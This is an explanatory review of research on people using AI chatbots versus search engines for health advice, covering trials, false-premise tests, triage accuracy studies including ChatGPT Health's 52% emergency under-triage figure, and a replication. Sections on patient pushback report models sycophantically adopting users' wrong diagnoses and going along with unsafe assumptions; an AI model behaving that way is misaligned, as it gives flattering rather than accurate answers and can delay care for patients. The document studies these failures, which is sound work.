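Participants in the Oxford, German and Australian experiments were all dealing with somebody else's problem. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI and science at Stanford University, made this point about the Oxford trial in the New York Times article. People may talk to a chatbot differently when the illness is their own.

It isn't obvious whether testing these tools with actors instead of patients favours chatbots or search engines. If a chatbot asks a man with a tight chest whether the pain gets worse when he breathes in, he can take a breath and find out. An actor can answer only if the scenario mentions it, so the chatbot gains less from being able to ask questions, one of its main advantages over a list of web pages. However, the scenario also gives the actor facts already chosen as relevant. A real patient might not think to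 mention the tablets he started last month, and then a chatbot would do worse than in the trial.

Participants' motivation is a smaller concern. The German participants earned €0.53 for about four minutes, plus €0.06 for a correct final decision, and people would presumably try harder if they had the chest pain themselves. But low effort lowers scores in all groups of a randomised trial, so it affects the comparison between tools less than it affects the absolute scores.

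The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The Oxford researchers tested models that were among the best in late 2024, and OpenAI told the New York Times that it had since phased out the version they used. It also said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

That could help a good deal with missing details. Better medical knowledge would help less with naming the condition, because the old models already scored 94.9% when they had the full scenario. Their advice on what to do had much more room for improvement. The hardest thing to predict is whether people would now accept the right answer when they see it. A newer model might give one clear recommendation where GPT-4o gave a list, but people could still ignore it. Mahdi's team plans similar studies over time and in other countries and languages, which should show how much has changed.

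The control groups also make it hard to say exactly what the chatbots were compared with. People in the Oxford control group could go straight to the National Health Service website, which is probably more reliable than the average search result. If a few did, search would have looked better than it is. In Australia, Google had introduced its AI summaries the month before Simmich and colleagues began recruiting. The summaries appeared only for people who were logged in, so the researchers told participants to open a private window, but could not check that everyone did.

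The control group in the Oxford trial used a mixture of methods, as patients do when they don't use a chatbot. This makes the comparison suitable for someone deciding whether to recommend chatbots to patients. The mixture is a problem only for a reader who wants to know how a chatbot compares with a list of web pages alone.

### The DeepSeek trial

Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan ran a much larger trial designed to make that narrower comparison. It took place between 27 April and 1 July 2025, with 6,360 adults from mainland China. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

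ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a study whose design closely resembles Levine and Mehrotra's. Each participant judged one of 48 short vignettes, looked for information and then judged it again. One group used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in either v3 or r1. The other used a search engine such as Baidu, Google or Bing. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced doctors and to several language models on their own.

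With so many people, the trial should detect quite small effects. If the two groups were about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 2.5 percentage points between them. Comparing participants' answers before and after using each tool would also show whether it improved their decisions or just didn't make them worse, which the Oxford trial's comparison between groups could not. One of the two main measures is the share of people who choose exactly the right level of urgency out of four, so it would rightly count seeing a doctor the next day about a heart attack as a mistake.

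The search group was not allowed to use any named chatbot, according to the copy of the registry entry on the trials website Syfrah (2025). The rule doesn't mention AI summaries in search results, so some of these participants may have read a language model's answer anyway.

The researchers submitted the trial to the registry on 17 November 2025, more than four months after the last participant had finished. Registration normally shows that researchers chose their measures before they saw the data, but this one came too late to show that, which could affect how far to trust the results when they come.

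They also excluded people who finished implausibly fast, which meant under three minutes in the search group and under six minutes in the DeepSeek group. Reading a chatbot's replies may well take longer, but a careless participant who finished in four minutes would be dropped only from the DeepSeek group, which would make DeepSeek look better. Other researchers could test this by applying the same limit to both groups, but they would need the individual answers, which the team will not share, according to the registry entry.

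## Where the exchange between patient and chatbot goes wrong

Much of what goes wrong in a health conversation happens because chatbots tend to answer the question as the patient asks it. A patient may leave out an important fact, build a mistaken belief into the question, or object to a correct answer until the chatbot drops it. A web page does not change when its reader objects, but the reader has to find the right page and judge it alone.

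### What the first message leaves out

The man with the tight chest may type only "tight chest", because he doesn't know that the stairs and his arm matter. Missing details like these led to some of the bad advice in the Oxford trial. A doctor would ask about them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want a chatbot that does the same.

The researchers, who work at Google, first interviewed 33 people as they used experimental chatbots for their own health questions. In the first round, ten people compared a chatbot that answered at once with one that asked questions for four turns before it answered. Eight preferred the chatbot that asked questions first, and all ten replied to its questions.

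In the second round, the chatbot put its questions inside long answers, sometimes in the middle. Only one person in ten replied to the questions directly, and another thought they were rhetorical. So a chatbot could ask the man about his arm and still not get an answer. To fix this, the researchers kept the questions in the main column of the screen and showed the answer so far in a second column.

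They then ran an experiment in which 130 US adults used both this new chatbot and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes each, without knowing which was which. In the conversations people agreed to share, the new chatbot's first reply contained a clarifying question 87.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for ordinary Gemini. (The paper also gives a figure of 96%, which seems to include open-ended questions, such as what the user hopes to achieve.) Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted about five turns with the new chatbot and just over three with Gemini.

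People found the new chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. They had no clear preference about which was easier to use or which they would choose next time. The experiment measured only their opinions, so it can't show whether the extra questions led to more accurate answers or better decisions. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, which may partly explain why people favored the new one.

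More context should improve a chatbot's answers, since the models in the Oxford trial did better with the full scenario than with participants' own descriptions. But a chatbot may not ask the right questions to get that context. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply telling models to ask clarifying questions made them less accurate.

Newer models probably ask follow-up questions more often, as OpenAI reports a sixfold rise. But six times a rate of 2% would be only 12%, and the recent models in the InclusionMed tests still did worst at gathering and clarifying information.

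A search engine doesn't ask the man anything either, but a good web page on chest pain may make up for that. Because the page is written for everyone with chest pain, it will usually list pain spreading to the arm as a reason to call an ambulance, and he may recognise his own symptom. A chatbot that tailors its answer to the two words he typed might not mention arm pain. With the web page, though, he has to decide whether a dull ache counts.

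### When the question contains a mistake

A 67-year-old woman who takes insulin for diabetes stubs her toe. It turns red, and she asks how to remove the splinter she thinks is in it. The safe response is to tell her to have the toe examined promptly, because foot infections can quickly become serious in people with diabetes. Even correct instructions for removing a splinter could do harm.

For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. In each case, the doctor had corrected a false or unsafe assumption instead of answering the question as asked. The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and checked whether each model pointed out a false assumption and whether it went along with one anyway.

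| Model | Pointed out a false assumption | Went along with one anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

At least 61% of GPT-5's answers must have done both, as when a model warns the woman not to touch her toe and then explains how to get the splinter out. The test is strict but seems fair. It counts any instructions for removing the splinter against the model, even alongside advice to get help. But doctors reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had pointed out a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less, so a reader looking for instructions could easily miss it.

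Most health questions do not rest on false assumptions. The researchers found their 1,103 examples among 33,090 exchanges, or about one in thirty, though they had also filtered out some unsuitable ones. They did not test whether the models wrongly "correct" patients whose assumptions are true.

Telling the models to look for false assumptions before answering hardly helped the best ones. GPT-5 went along with the assumptions in 72% of cases, down from 73%, and Claude in 55%, down from 60%. Even when the researchers supplied a list of the false assumptions, GPT-5 still went along with them in 60% of cases and Claude in 33%, so failing to spot them is only part of the problem. Sambara and colleagues suggest that training may teach models that being helpful means answering the question asked.

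Models are also more likely to accept a false belief if the user states it forcefully. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models that work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They presented about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report supporting the claim. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report. Only about 15% of the claims came from a health dataset, so the rates for patients' questions could differ.

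Reasoning made the models somewhat more accurate but also less likely to give a neutral answer, so their wrong answers sounded more certain.

In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's answers to real cancer patients' questions scored higher on average than social workers' answers, 4.13 against 3.20. But the doctors in the study noticed that models often answered questions containing a false assumption without correcting it.

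Chatbots may well do better than search engines here, although none of these studies tested a search engine. If the woman with diabetes searches for how to remove a splinter, some of the pages she finds may warn people with diabetes to see a doctor, but she has to open one of those pages and notice the warning. If she mentions her diabetes to a chatbot, it might connect that to her question about the splinter.

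### When only the wording changes

A chatbot may give a man different advice for the same condition depending on whether he writes that his chest feels tight or that it feels as if an elephant is sitting on it and he's freaking out.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten doctors and five models responded to changes in the wording of patients' cases. For each case, the doctors and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers then had GPT-4o make some cases more emotional or colloquial, make others more hesitant, and change or remove the patient's gender in others.

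On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the agreed answers 91.7% of the time, and the doctors did so 90.5% of the time. When the descriptions became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. Some of that fall may be reasonable, because a rewrite can make a symptom sound worse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. Averaged over all the kinds of rewriting, the models' accuracy still fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points, and GPT-4o's fell by 3.6. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, partly because the researchers had chosen cases on which the doctors' advice was stable. All five models are also old by now.

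More recent models answer differently depending on whether a question is phrased positively or negatively. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pairs of questions such as whether a treatment works and whether it doesn't. The models received the same summaries of clinical trials for both questions in a pair.

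The two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs when the questions were worded differently, and in 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. Changing the wording therefore lowered agreement by only about 4 percentage points, while almost a quarter of pairs differed even when the wording was identical. Not all of these differences were contradictions, since a change from "no difference" to "uncertain" also counted. Even so, a single answer about a treatment is a weak basis for a decision.

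Wording mattered more in longer conversations, where the simulated user asked about the treatment, mentioned a friend's good or bad experience with it, and then announced a decision. In these conversations, the conclusions agreed 70.7% of the time when the wording was opposite and 78.4% when it was the same. Using everyday words instead of medical terms did not make the models more sensitive to positive or negative wording. This is mildly reassuring for patients who don't know the medical terms, although the models already had the right documents and didn't need to find them.

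Wording affects search results too. Searching for the dangers of melatonin will probably bring up different pages than searching for its benefits. But the page titles make it fairly obvious that the results are one-sided, whereas nothing in a chatbot's answer indicates that the opposite question might have led to another conclusion.

### When the patient disagrees

A patient may not accept the chatbot's answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models then show sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. They used 1,391 cases from exam questions and published case reports, and nine models each gave a list of likely diagnoses. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, also played the patient in every conversation, insisting on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptom.

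On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when it was plausible. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, adopting a plausible wrong diagnosis 10.7% and 15.7% of the time, respectively. The researchers describe these two as the current free models of the two most widely used chatbots. Claude never accepted a disease that the researchers had made up. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma 3, an older Google model, accepted one in half of them.

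These rates leave out cases where a model under pressure switches to a third diagnosis, which happens often. When the patient suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time and Claude 29.5%. When the patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Most models changed it far less often after a neutral follow-up question.

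In this experiment, the chatbots did more harm than good when they changed their answers. On the exam cases, three turns of pressure lowered the accuracy of Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna by about 12 percentage points. A chatbot that never reconsidered would be dangerous too, because patients are sometimes right. Both models might do better in normal use, because the researchers had switched off their reasoning modes. The cases also contained more medical detail than most patients would give.

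Models are harder to sway on factual questions. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with publicly available weights on false claims about 500 medical questions. The models gave in 6.99% of the time when the user challenged a correct answer, and 2.53% when the false claim was in the first question. The rate after a challenge ranged from 0.4% to 14.1% across models. One likely reason for the lower rates is that a factual question often has a settled answer, while a set of symptoms usually fits several diagnoses.

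The models gave in more often to users presented as doctors than to users presented as laypeople. Giving the models the verified answer in advance reduced how often they gave in after a challenge from 7.8% to 6.3%.

Real patients may also argue for longer. *MedPRESS* (2026) describes a five-turn test in which the user first states an unsafe belief and then defends it with personal experience, the opinions of friends and family, and things read or watched online. In one example, about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), the model GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the user only later in the conversation, so a test that recorded only the first answer would have missed the error.

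People who search can also avoid answers they don't like by opening another page, and most of Levine and Mehrotra's participants kept their first diagnosis after searching. But when a chatbot drops an answer after a patient objects, the patient may take the apparent change of mind as evidence that they were right.

### Deciding whether to believe it

Many people act on a chatbot's advice without checking it. Of the 63 chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey, 30 (48.4%) had followed the chatbot's advice and 12 (19.4%) had cross-checked what it told them, so at least 18 had followed the advice without checking it. (The percentages fit a total of 62 better than 63.)

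Both rates were lower than for search engines. Distrust doesn't easily explain the difference, since people rated their sources about equally trustworthy. Perhaps they asked chatbots about less important things. To check something they had read online, people most often chose to ask a health professional.

Mayerhofer and colleagues observed 22 people who had web results next to the chatbot's answer, so they could check it straight away. Eight switched from the search results to the chatbot because they couldn't find what they wanted. People tended not to switch back out of dissatisfaction, since the chatbot always gave them an answer. Some returned to the search results to check its answers, including one who remarked that chatbots sometimes make things up.

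Most of the participants' checks were superficial. In the 45 tasks where they used both tools, they looked at where a page came from in 27, but checked whether sources agreed with each other in only 14. Five of the 22 participants never checked anything. Only one asked the chatbot for the studies behind its answer, and that person got the question right.

Overall, people who checked the chatbot's answer were no more likely to be right. Checking may still help, but looking at a page's web address can't replace reading what the page says about the question. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also found that, for questions that models got wrong, a search can repeat the same mistake.

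The people who used only the chatbot hardly ever checked it. They had been more confident in their answers beforehand (3.5 out of 7) than those who used both tools (2.2). If the same is true of patients, those with the firmest beliefs may be the least likely to look at a second source.

Warnings may not be enough to change this. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people about sycophancy changed what they thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

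Search results show several named sources, so readers can easily compare them, but they still have to judge which to trust. Chatbots now often link to sources too, but the links help only if the patient opens them. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews often didn't support the text that cited them.

### Writing a better question

Patients could learn to ask chatbots about their health more safely. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the British organisation Patient Safety Learning, asks whether Britain's National Health Service should help teach them. He notes that the service has no obvious mandate to teach people how to use commercial products. It is also unclear what the service should teach, because researchers have tested most of the possible advice on models and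 not on patients.

Teaching patients to write elaborate prompts does not seem worthwhile. In May 2025 and February 2026, Kopka and Feufel gave ten ChatGPT models 45 real patients' descriptions of their symptoms (*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*). With a plain request for triage, the models were right 63.3% of the time. Accuracy was 67.6% with a longer prompt that told them to consider whether the case resembled a typical one, recall the usual decision and imagine carrying it out. It was 66.7% with another prompt that told them to form an interpretation of the case and question it.

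Most of the gain came from identifying more cases that needed only self-care. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, gained little or nothing. The cases included only two emergencies, which the models always identified with the plain request but occasionally missed with the longer prompts.

Simpler changes look more promising. The first is for patients to recognise when not to use a chatbot. Someone whose chest has been tight for half an hour and whose left arm aches should call emergency services before typing anything, as should anyone who has chest tightness with breathlessness, sweating or jaw pain.

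The woman of 24 with a sore spot on her chest has none of these signs and has time to ask. She might type "pulled chest muscle how to treat", which leaves out nearly everything and assumes that she already knows the cause. A better message would be:

"I'm 24. I did my first weights session two days ago, and since then I've had one sore spot on the left of my chest. It hurts when I press it. The pain doesn't spread, and I'm not short of breath, dizzy or feverish. I take the contraceptive pill and have no long-term illnesses. What could this be, and do I need to see anyone? Before you answer, ask me about anything important I've left out. Tell me which warning signs would mean I need urgent help, and link to the health service pages that support your advice."

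She might not have thought to mention the pill, but it slightly raises the risk of blood clots, and a clot in the lung can cause chest pain. The evidence for each step varies:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Call emergency services first if there are danger signs | Expert advice only; none of these studies tested it |
| Give age, timing, other symptoms and medicines | Models in the Oxford trial did better with full descriptions, but nobody there taught patients to write them |
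| Ask what it could be without suggesting a diagnosis | Tested on models, with simulated patients |
| Invite questions before the answer | People liked a chatbot trained to ask, but nobody measured accuracy, and telling models to ask has backfired |
| Ask for warning signs | Expert advice only; doctors often give it at the end of an appointment |
| Ask for sources and open them | Little evidence that it leads to better decisions |

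If a patient doubts a chatbot's answer, asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test, because the question alone may lead the model to change a correct diagnosis. She would do better to add a new fact, or to ask what supports or contradicts a diagnosis such as muscle strain. She could also start a new chat and ask the question again in different words. If the answers disagree, the question is less settled than either answer suggested, and she can ask a pharmacist or doctor. These suggestions follow from experiments on models, but none of the experiments tested them with patients.

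A fuller message also reveals more about the patient. Flashman observes that few people seem to ask where the information they type into these products goes or who might see it. The patient can leave out her name, address and patient number without making the answer worse.

If she decides to see a doctor, she can use the same message as notes for the appointment. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that one of their main uses of chatbots was to help them communicate with their doctors. The doctor then has a chance to correct anything the chatbot got wrong.

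## Whether chatbots send people to care in time

An appointment next week is too late for a doctor to correct a chatbot's mistake if the patient needs a hospital tonight. Recent chatbots recognise most emergencies when they get a full description, and when they make mistakes, they usually send people to care they don't need. The most widely reported test, from January 2026, had much worse results. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. But that figure comes from cases of two illnesses, and one of them accounts for most of the failures.

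### Triage before the current models

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well people and programs judge where to seek care. Language models chose the right level of urgency 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%, and symptom checkers 11.5% to 90.0%.

Those ranges make language models look somewhat better at triage than the people who use them. The review's averages for separate levels of urgency are less flattering:

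| Agreed level of care | Laypeople | Language models | Symptom checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 67.9% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Non-emergency | 70.8% | 94.1% | 69.7% |
| Self-care | 35.6% | 10.8% | 42.1% |

Like laypeople, the language models missed about a third of emergencies, and they hardly ever advised anyone to stay at home. Their score of 94.1% in the middle row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that told everybody to see a doctor this week would score 100% there.

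The highest score for a language model comes from *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a small study of emergency department patients. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors on 28 of 37 patients (76%), and the symptom checker Ada agreed on 23. But GPT-4's advice was unsafe for eight patients and Ada's for five, a difference that could easily be chance. The older GPT-3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15.

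Only a few of the 19 studies tested language models, and those models are now very old. Most of the studies also used invented cases that were more clear-cut than the ones people bring to these tools.

### ChatGPT Health in its first week

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood results.

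They then sent each vignette in 16 variants, making 960 messages. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle, such as a lack of transport, or another person's opinion ("My friend said it's nothing serious"). ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct answers from clinical guidelines, and their independent ratings agreed closely.

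For half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the other half, which had a single correct answer:

| Agreed level of care | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
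| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health's answers clustered in the middle of the scale. The over-triage at the top of the table is fairly mild, because the chatbot mostly suggested a routine appointment to patients who could have stayed at home and sent none of them to an emergency department.

When patients should have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health's advice was too urgent in 34.4% of answers if the message included test results and in 95.3% if it didn't. In one scenario, a 24-year-old man had a sore throat. When he mentioned a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health always told him to stay at home. When he gave only his symptoms, it told him to see a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, often because he might have strep. The researchers counted staying at home as the correct answer in both versions, although the man without a test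 result knows less about whether he has strep. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat haven't had a test, so the higher rate is probably closer to what they would experience.

The friend's opinion measurably affected only the vignettes where the doctors accepted two levels. In those, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of cases when the message contained such a remark and 3.3% when it didn't. According to the paper's abstract, most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 out of 40, and the doctors still accepted nearly all of the changed answers that followed a remark. Race and sex had no clear effect, but the test was too small to rule out a sizeable effect of race. The results fit anything from about 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more.

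### Where the 52% comes from

The researchers had only four emergency vignettes with a single correct answer: two illnesses, each in two versions. With 16 variants of each, that made 64 responses, of which 33 were not urgent enough. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each vignette:

| Illness | What the message contained | Under-triaged |
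|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Of the 33 failures, 28 concern the same patient, a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood also contains slightly too much carbon dioxide, a sign that breathing may be starting to fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned the carbon dioxide in its explanation, but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, and usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

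The other patient is 23 and has type 1 diabetes. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, and doctors treat even mild cases as emergencies. When this patient described only symptoms, such as thirst and nausea, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time. When blood results were included, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but sometimes described the normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. Test results had improved its advice on sore throats but seem to have worsened it here, though the difference is only five answers.

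Sixteen nearly identical messages about one asthma attack show how consistently ChatGPT Health misjudges that attack, but they are poor evidence of how often it misses emergencies in general. One of the journal's reviewers made much the same point in the *Peer Review File* (2026), noting that the variations hardly affected the advice, so the study did not really amount to 960 separate tests.

After the first round of reviews, the researchers added four emergencies with more obvious signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 gives 33 failures in 192, or 17%. Both this rate and the original one depend on the mix of emergencies tested, so neither is the true rate. Including more strokes would lower the figure, and including more asthma attacks would raise it. The team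 also ran the extra tests later, on 27 January, and OpenAI could have changed the model in between.

Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well but struggled when the urgency depended on how an illness would develop over time. This explanation fits the asthma case but fits the diabetes case less well, because ChatGPT Health always recognised that emergency from the symptoms alone. Two illnesses are not enough to establish a pattern. None of the six emergencies was a heart attack, so the study provides little evidence about what the man with the tight chest would have been told.

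### The same cases in four formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to pick one triage level from a fixed list, relying only on the information provided, even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer objected that patients don't write messages like this and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The researchers acknowledged the limitation but did not try other wordings.

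OpenAI raised a similar objection after publication. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the format matters. They gave the 60 original vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each message was either the original or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts. For each version, the model either had to pick a letter or could answer in its own words. A doctor checked the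 rewritten messages, and two language models sorted the free answers into the four levels.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forced choice | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten | Forced choice | 84.4% | 21% |

Allowing free answers instead of a forced choice made little difference to overall accuracy, but under-triage of emergencies rose from 17% to 50%, about the same as the headline figure in the Mount Sinai test. This suggests that the forced choice did not cause the failures in that test.

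Most of that rise seems to come from how the free answers were scored. Every free answer that counted as a miss was rated as advising care within 24 to 48 hours. When the patient with diabetes described only symptoms, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The scale has no level for "today", and the graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore the "if" part, so they often chose 24 to 48 hours. When the same models had to answer the same message by picking a lettered option, they chose the emergency department every time.

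A keyword search found that about 60% of all the free answers to rewritten messages included a plan like this, in which the need for more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient.

A patient who owns a meter and follows the whole plan will get to hospital. But each "if" in the plan is another point where the patient can make a mistake, and people in the Oxford trial often failed to use correct information that a chatbot had given them. Someone who reads "be seen today", feels a little better after a glass of water and never checks their ketones would be in danger.

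The Macquarie team had a doctor review 23 of the answers without seeing the graders' scores. The doctor rated 20 as safe, including two of the free answers about these emergencies. The doctor also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department when the message gave only symptoms. The three Mount Sinai doctors thought otherwise, so some of the "failures" may be disagreements between doctors. This argument is weaker for the asthma patient whose blood results showed raised carbon dioxide, because "today" could be too late for someone whose breathing is starting to fail. The models sent that patient to the emergency department in all 12 forced-choice answers, but in only seven or eight of 12 free answers, depending on the grader.

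In an earlier experiment with a different description of an asthma attack, the Macquarie team had found that the format mattered in the opposite direction. They asked each of five models about it 25 times in each format:

| Model | Recommended emergency care, forced choice | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
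| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The first version of their paper concluded from experiments like this that the format caused the failures, not the models' ability. After the larger study, they withdrew that general claim and changed the title. A forced choice can apparently hide good advice in one case and turn a hesitant answer into the right one in another.

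### How much of the finding survives

The replication is a strong reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. Given the original messages in the original format, six other models under-triaged the patient in only 8 of 48 responses. All eight concerned the asthma patient who gave only symptoms, and no model missed the ketoacidosis.

It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which the Macquarie team could not test because it wasn't available in Australia. They also ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, the one with a white man, no obstacle and no friend's opinion. ChatGPT Health had made one mistake on those four messages. The 17% should therefore be compared with one in four, and a single mistake is far too little evidence to show that ChatGPT Health was better or worse than the others.

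The variants they left out may matter. In their earlier study, the team gave two models the symptoms-only asthma and ketoacidosis messages in the original format, using all 16 variants of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 32 messages. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 16, close to the Mount Sinai result. It recognised the ketoacidosis in all eight messages that contained only the patient's own account, but in only one of the eight that also included someone else's opinion of how serious it was. Patients often mention such opinions, so this result is more worrying than the effect on borderline cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues reported.

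The format also can't explain why products perform differently on the same test. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the Mount Sinai emergencies (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*). It under-triaged a quarter of the cases that gave only symptoms and none of those that included test results. ChatGPT Health did worse, perhaps partly because it was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, when the Mount Sinai team tested it.

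It is still unknown whether follow-up questions would have helped, because neither Ramaswamy and colleagues nor Fraile Navarro and colleagues allowed a second message. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because it gave ChatGPT Health clear and complete information, and real patients often leave details out. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot can ask for what is missing, but this would help only if it asked the right question and the patient answered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that models could ask questions and all get the same replies. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

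Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded from the Mount Sinai and Oxford studies that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). That is good advice for anyone who can phone a nurse or doctor instead, but it is less clearly right for someone who can otherwise only guess, since laypeople without help missed about a third of emergencies in the 2025 review.

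Newer models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing and lung problems, with 150 answers from each, 50 of them to high-risk cases:

| Chatbot | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Over-triage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
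| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

ChatGPT did best, but its 8% miss rate was far above the rate of under 1% that OpenAI reported in July for its latest GPT-5 models. Four misses in 50 would be very unlikely if the true rate were 1%. Probably either the respiratory cases were harder than OpenAI's, or the two sets of doctors used different thresholds for when a patient needs care.

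### Suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric emergencies

The Mount Sinai researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health offered help to people with suicidal thoughts. It can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. They tested seven scenarios, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only how he felt, but in none when he also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide.

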